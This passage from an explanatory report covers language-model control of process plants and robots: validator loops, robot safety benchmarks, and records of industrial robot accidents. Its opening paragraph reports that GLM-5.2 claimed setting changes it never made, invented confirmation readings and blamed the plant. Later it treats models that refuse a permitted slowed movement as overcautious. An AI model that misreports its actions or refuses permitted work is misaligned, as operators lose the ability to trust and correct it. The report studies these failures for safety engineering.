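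More worryingly, the models reported changes that they had not made in at least four of the 14 runs. In one run, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When readings twice showed that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 per cent of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the information it had at the time, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

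A safety layer can refuse a bad command but cannot issue one that the model failed to send. In these runs, a missing command only left a chamber slightly too cool. If pressure were rising in a reactor and the model falsely reported that it had already reduced the feed, an operator might wait instead of acting. The operator could find the error by checking the safety layer's log, which records every accepted and refused command. An interlock triggered by the pressure itself would not depend on the model's report.

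Joo and Kim found a partial remedy for unsupported claims. In two runs, the program managing the test put the current readings into each prompt and asked again whenever the model replied without using a tool. Unsupported claims fell to 31–38 per cent, compared with 47–59 per cent in similar runs, though the two runs were also shorter.

The researchers also replayed the plant's records to test how models use lessons from past incidents. The models searched a journal of these lessons in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, but they used the relevant lesson when the researchers put it directly into the prompt. A company that gives a model access to a database of accident reports should therefore not assume that the model will read them.

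### Proposals, validators and fallbacks

The Korean safety layer checked individual settings against fixed limits. A more ambitious design also checks whether a whole recovery plan would work. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out the steps:

1. Monitoring software detects a fault, such as a blocked pipe or a failing pump.
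2. A program looks up the relevant equipment, operating states and limits in a database and adds them to the prompt.
3. The language model proposes an action, such as opening a bypass or reducing the feed.
4. A separate validator accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. If the validator accepts it, the plant's ordinary controllers carry it out. If not, the model receives the reason and tries again.
6. After a set number of failures, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over.

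The validator can be symbolic or simulation-based. A symbolic validator compares the proposal with a map of the plant, checking, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant may move from its present state to the proposed one. This is quick, but it does not predict the proposal's effects. A simulation-based validator applies the proposal to a computer model of the plant and rejects it if the simulated plant breaks a limit or recovers too slowly. It can catch a temperature target within the permitted range that the cooling system cannot reach.

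In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested an early version of the loop on abstract plants, represented by 180 randomly generated maps of operating states. They asked models to find a path from a fault to normal operation on each map. With up to five corrections, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, then tested the full design on two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. They ran each fault ten times with each model:

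| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks, five faults | 50 of 50 runs | 41 of 50 runs |
| Reactor, three faults | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

In one reactor fault, deposits reduced the flow of heat to the cooling system, and the temperature kept rising even with the cooling at its maximum. The accepted plan reduced the feed, so the reactor made less heat but also less product. The model gave up output because the validator would have rejected a plan that left the reactor too hot, so the model did not need to value safety above output to produce this plan.

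A validator can catch the kind of mistakes GPT-4o-mini made in the mixing plant. The model never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it sometimes switched on extra ones, including a main pump that was already failing. Corrections did not always help. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and none of the runs that needed a correction recovered. The fallback took over in those runs, which the researchers count as failures of the model, although the plant may have kept running.

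Repeated attempts also give unsafe proposals more chances to pass the validator. Suppose the validator mistakenly accepts 1 in 100 unsafe proposals. If a model makes five different unsafe proposals in a row, the chance that the validator accepts at least one is nearly 5 per cent. A low limit on attempts reduces this risk but means using the fallback more frequently, which often results in lost production.

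The design has other limits. A simulation can test a plan only against faults that engineers have modelled, and unfamiliar faults are the main reason for using a language model. If the simulation starts from a faulty sensor reading, a dangerous plan may pass the test. The loop also took around 30 to 55 seconds on average in these tests, which is acceptable for a tank that takes minutes to fill but too slow for an arm that has half a second to stop. The robot-arm safety layer described earlier checks each movement in about half a millisecond.

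The validator also has to specify how human safety ranks against output. If its limits cover temperature, pressure and recovery time but not the crew beside the reactor, it will accept a plan that vents hot gas towards them. Vyas and colleagues would keep the plant's existing interlocks and shutdown systems underneath this arrangement, and log every proposal with the validator's decision.

A language model can also help to write the validator's rules. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses one to turn the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 into a condition that a program can check:

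$$d(t) \ge v_{\max}\,T_{\text{stop}} + d_{\text{offset}}$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance between the person and the robot, $v_{\max}$ a maximum speed, $T_{\text{stop}}$ the delay before the robot stops and $d_{\text{offset}}$ an extra margin. The model no longer has to be involved once engineers have approved the rule, but they would need to check it carefully. ISO 13849 mainly concerns the reliability of safety functions, so the model probably drew some of the formula from its general knowledge. The formula for speed and separation monitoring in ISO/TS 15066 counts the person's movement and the robot's separately, but this one uses a single speed. If that speed were only the robot's, the distance would be too short for someone walking towards the robot.

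### Robots and physical danger

A model that controls a robot also has to recognise danger from camera images and account for what the robot can safely do. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark tests both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) explains that the benchmark's scenarios draw on real injury records. One part tests whether a model can identify how an action could hurt someone and how badly. Another tests whether it keeps to a particular robot's limits, such as the force it may use, and a third uses video of a developing danger.

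*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30 per cent when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. For comparison, the lowest integrity level for a process-plant shutdown system allows it to miss at most 1 demand in 10. The two figures measure different things, because benchmark questions are not a sample of real demands, but a model with such a high violation rate would be a poor candidate for a safety function.

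*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also found that models performed differently on text than on images or video, and that smaller models and models with less time to reason typically did worse. This trade-off is awkward for robots near people, which need answers quickly. Extra training in reasoning about safety improved the results. Google DeepMind also gives its robots lower-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions, rather than relying on the model alone.

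These results are also from 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 with a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* describes the test as necessary but insufficient, because a model's test results do not certify a whole robot or determine what the robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

*Inspect Robots* (2026), a smaller test of more recent models, gave six models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. In most trials, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. These refusals are reassuring about openly malicious orders, but factory accidents seldom begin with an order to hurt someone. A model that refuses such an order may still move a robot too fast when a legitimate order conflicts with a safety rule.

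*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested that conflict for a humanoid robot working near a person. The prompt contained five rules based on the industrial robot standard and ranked them, with stopping for a nearby person first. If someone was within 1 metre, for example, the robot could move at no more than 30 per cent of full speed, and within half a metre it had to stop. Across 100 commands, the simulated person came closer, the camera failed, the battery ran down and the operator sometimes told the robot to ignore the speed limit.

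Unlike ManagerBench, this test lets a model slow down. With someone 0.8 metres away, the correct response to a full-speed command is to move at 30 per cent speed. Refusing to move is overcautious, moving at 50 per cent is only partly compliant, and moving at full speed is a violation. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reduced the speed to the permitted maximum instead of refusing.

Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 committed few or no violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary, which costs less to run, reduced other behavioural problems by 42 to 57 per cent for all three models but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 a session. The same cost-saving change could therefore make one model safer and another more dangerous.

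The models were small, and the reported sessions used text commands and artificial sensor readings. The models ranked in the same order in a preliminary simulation, and the team plans to run tests on the physical robot.

Bajrami and colleagues point out that a simple program can enforce a half-metre limit perfectly, without a language model. They chose such rules because a model that cannot follow them should not be trusted with vaguer ones, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first or pausing when a worker seems distracted. A language model might be useful for these vaguer rules, but the benchmark does not yet test them.

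## Accident records and surveys of disabled safeguards

Most of the robots in accident records are traditional industrial machines that repeat programmed movements, and few if any of them computed a trade-off between injuring a person and damaging a part. The records can still help someone write a cost function, because they show what people were doing when a robot hurt them and whether the robot could have detected them.

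### What people were doing when robots hurt them

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power.

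At least 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5 per cent) happened during maintenance. The records describe the job in 17 of these, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Maintenance is recorded in 42 per cent of the deaths up to 2004 and 73 per cent of the later ones. Better records probably explain some of that rise, since the later descriptions also name the type of robot much more often.

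South Korean data show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 robot accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 per cent, and installation or preparation for 11 per cent. The other 46 per cent happened while the robot was operating, but Lee and colleagues say these also involved abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot. A designer who tests a controller only on its normal cycle therefore leaves out the situations in which most of these people were hurt.

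The injuries also show which body parts a safeguard has to detect. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues conclude that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs, because a system that recognises only whole bodies can miss a hand reaching into a gripper. In the Korean data, 90 of the 369 accidents injured the head or face, where the rules for collaborative robots do not allow any impact.

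The largest collection covers milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved no more than seven days off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from slips, trips and falls, so many had nothing to do with a moving arm. Claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, but without a reliable count of employees they could not calculate injury rates.

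### What the records leave out

The American census has no separate code for robots, so researchers have to search short descriptions for keywords, and the results depend heavily on the search. Government researchers had earlier found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety*, about 50% more than Layne found over a slightly longer period. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes.

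Some deaths went unnoticed for years. The US public-health agency (CDC, 1985) described a 1984 death as the country's first documented robot fatality, but a robot had killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979.

Accident descriptions often omit the facts a designer would most want to know. In Ohio, 55 per cent of claims did not show whether the robot was in a cage, and 33 per cent did not show whether it had power. The records also miss some injuries, because the Ohio system does not cover most very large employers and workers who fear retaliation may not file a claim.

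None of these studies measures the hours people spend near robots, so they cannot be used to estimate the probabilities $p$ and $q$ in the arm's stopping rule. Robot-related deaths in the United States stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while worldwide installations rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 robots a year. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but the figures do not show by how much.

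Compensation claims are an even worse source for $W$, the weight on an injury. The one death in the Ohio data cost $154,863, while six permanent total disabilities cost an average of $677,737 each. A cost function that used these amounts would treat a death as less than a quarter as bad as a permanent total disability and value a life at about one-ninetieth of the official American figure. The amounts are what the insurance system paid or expected to pay, which includes no medical care after a worker's death.

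### People whom the machine did not detect

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan was having problems, and Robert Williams was sent to fetch parts by hand. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that Williams climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. He was 25. The robot kept working, and nobody found his body for half an hour.

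According to *Robot hazards* (Kirschgens, Ugarte and colleagues, 2018), no alarm warned Williams that the arm was coming, and nothing on the robot could change its behaviour when a person was present. Even an infinite penalty for injury would have made no difference, because the controller had no reading that distinguished an aisle with Williams in it from an empty one and would have given both the same score.

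In November 2023, a robot lifting boxes of peppers onto pallets at a produce-packing site in South Korea killed a man in his forties who was checking its sensor. It seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Early news reports said that the robot had mistaken him for a box. Police later described it as a simple machine for picking up boxes, without advanced AI, and said that he had approached it holding a box, which may have set it off. If so, the robot may have detected the box correctly and had no means of detecting the man.

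The stopping rule shows how little a larger weight can do about this. Suppose the heavy arm, which would kill half the people within its reach, is holding its £2,000 part. A worker is standing in front of it, but its software puts the chance that anyone is there at one in a million. The arm stops only if

$$W > \frac{L}{pq} = \frac{2{,}000}{0.000001 \times 0.5} = £4 \text{ billion}$$

A weight that large would also make the arm stop for almost every flicker in its sensor readings. With better detection, an ordinary weight would be enough to protect the worker.

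### Stops that bring people within reach

A stopped robot is still dangerous if someone has to go in and restart it. In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at the car-parts maker Ajin in Alabama, and Regina Elsea, 20, went into a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA said Ajin had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting up during maintenance.

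In 2020 the company pleaded guilty in a criminal case and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023). This amount is far more than the official British estimate of what a death costs an employer, but about a tenth of the American value of a statistical life.

In a similar accident in December 2024, an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a co-worker who did not know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old. The entrance sensors detected him going in, but restarting safely also depended on knowing whether he was still inside. That requires a sensor covering the inside of the cell or a lock that only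 the person inside can release.

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, an analysis of 303 accident reports, lists unexpected activation as one of seven recurring types of accident and sensor and signal errors as another. The two can combine, as they did for Elsea, when someone enters a cell because of a sensor fault and the cell then starts up.

The arm's stopping rule can include this risk. Let $r$ be the chance that a stop leads to an injury, for example because someone enters the cell to remove the ruined part and the robot restarts. If that injury is as serious as the one the stop is meant to prevent, stopping costs $L + rW$ on average and continuing costs $pqW$. The arm should stop when

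$$p > \frac{L}{qW} + \frac{r}{q}$$

With $L$ at £2,000, $W$ at £2 million and $q$ at 1 in 10, the threshold without restart risk is 1 per cent. A restart risk $r$ of 1 in 10,000 raises it to 1.1 per cent. Raising $W$ reduces only the 1 per cent part, so even with an infinite weight on injury the arm should not stop until $p$ exceeds 0.1 per cent, because below that level stopping endangers more people than it protects.

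The designer can also lower $r$, so this does not justify ignoring weak signals. If the arm can put its part down and resume by itself, nobody has to go in. In *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), NIOSH, the American workplace-safety research institute, similarly recommended diagnostic equipment that lets workers trace most faults from outside the robot's reach.

### Going around the safeguard

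People also get hurt because they bypass safeguards. In 1981, a maintenance worker named Kenji Urada climbed over a fence at a Japanese factory to repair a robot. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. Posch writes that Urada accidentally activated the robot's arm, which crushed him, and that his colleagues did not know they could turn it off by opening the fence.

The American who died in 1984 also avoided an interlocked gate. He operated a die-casting machine and apparently went in to clean scrap metal off the floor. The safety rail covered only two sides of the robot's work area, and no other functioning sensor could detect a person. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, in a spot he presumably thought was safe. He avoided the gate despite 15 years' experience in die-casting, a robotics course he had finished three weeks earlier, and warnings from his fellow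 workers about going in.

People often disable machine safeguards. In a 2006 report, the German accident insurers estimated from a survey that about 37 per cent of the safeguards on metalworking machines had been disabled, permanently or temporarily. They linked about a quarter of machine accidents to the practice. Reasons included working faster and doing jobs that the safeguards made difficult, such as setting up a machine or tracing a fault. The survey is 20 years old and covers one industry in one country, and its figures rest on respondents' judgement. But even if the true share were a third as large, disabled safeguards would matter far more than most of the component failures that engineers calculate.

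Suppose a scanner misses 1 person in 1,000 when it is on, and workers switch it off for a fraction $d$ of the time. If people enter the cell equally often in both conditions, the overall chance of a miss is

$$d + (1-d) \times 0.001$$

Switching the scanner off for 1 per cent of the time raises the chance of a miss from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and a more reliable circuit would hardly reduce that figure.

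Needless stops can therefore make a more sensitive safeguard the more dangerous choice. In this invented example, a wide detection zone stops the arm for every passing trolley, so workers disable it more often:

| Detection zone | People missed while it is on | Time disabled | People missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Narrow | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Although the wide zone is ten times better on paper, it is almost five times worse in use. A designer would have to observe the factory to find out how often workers disable each version. Removing the cause of the needless stops, for example by moving the trolley route, would let the factory keep the wide zone and give workers less reason to disable it.

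Calling such accidents unsafe behaviour can hide the reasons for them. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to people entering dangerous places. They trace that behaviour to causes such as haste, heavy workloads and tight delivery deadlines. Their categories are broad, and the share they assign to each deeper cause is open to doubt. Even so, the three company risk assessments they examined covered mechanical and other physical hazards but left out workload and deadlines.

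Managers may know that workers bypass safeguards and allow it. In July 2024, a supervisor at a Haier appliance factory in Alabama died while trying to service a door-moulding machine. Federal investigators found that the company let workers bypass the machine's safety doors (US Department of Labor, 2025). The local OSHA director said that Haier had "put production schedules and profit ahead of employee safety". The doors may have been well designed, but the company in effect gave production higher priority.

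### Why Piper Alpha's neighbours kept producing

People who must decide quickly whether to stop production face the same trade-off as the arm. On 6 July 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the disaster killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed oil into the same pipeline system and kept producing after the first explosion. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 that pressure from their production pushed oil back towards Piper's broken pipework and fed the fire.

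The managers of the two platforms had the authority to shut down. Cullen found that they were ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own, and that Claymore's manager was reluctant to take responsibility for stopping production. They had incomplete information about Piper and could hope that its crew would control the fire, so they could make this mistake without valuing oil above lives. Stopping would cause a certain, visible loss that the manager would have to answer for, while the benefit to people on another platform was uncertain.

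An earlier shutdown would have reduced the supply of oil to the fire, although some danger would have remained because the gas pipelines connected to Piper already held a great deal of fuel. A rule agreed beforehand could have required each platform to stop exporting oil as soon as a connected platform reported a major fire or stopped answering. The rule would have caused some needless shutdowns, but managers would not have had to justify each one during the emergency.

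### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A current lawsuit alleges a similar conflict during the design of a robot. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims it dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

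Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator. Futurism reports that the punch allegedly left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Gruendel says the company fired him days after he raised his concerns with its chief executive and chief engineer in September.

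A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel's allegations were false and that the company had dismissed him for poor performance. The company had not yet filed a response in court when Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* covered the case. Kalil quotes a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach to product development". That post was mainly about the robot's battery and predates the warnings described in the lawsuit.

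The allegations remain unproven, and the damaged refrigerator would not settle them. A gash in a steel door suggests a hard blow, but it does not show how badly the same blow would injure a person or how often the robot malfunctions near people.
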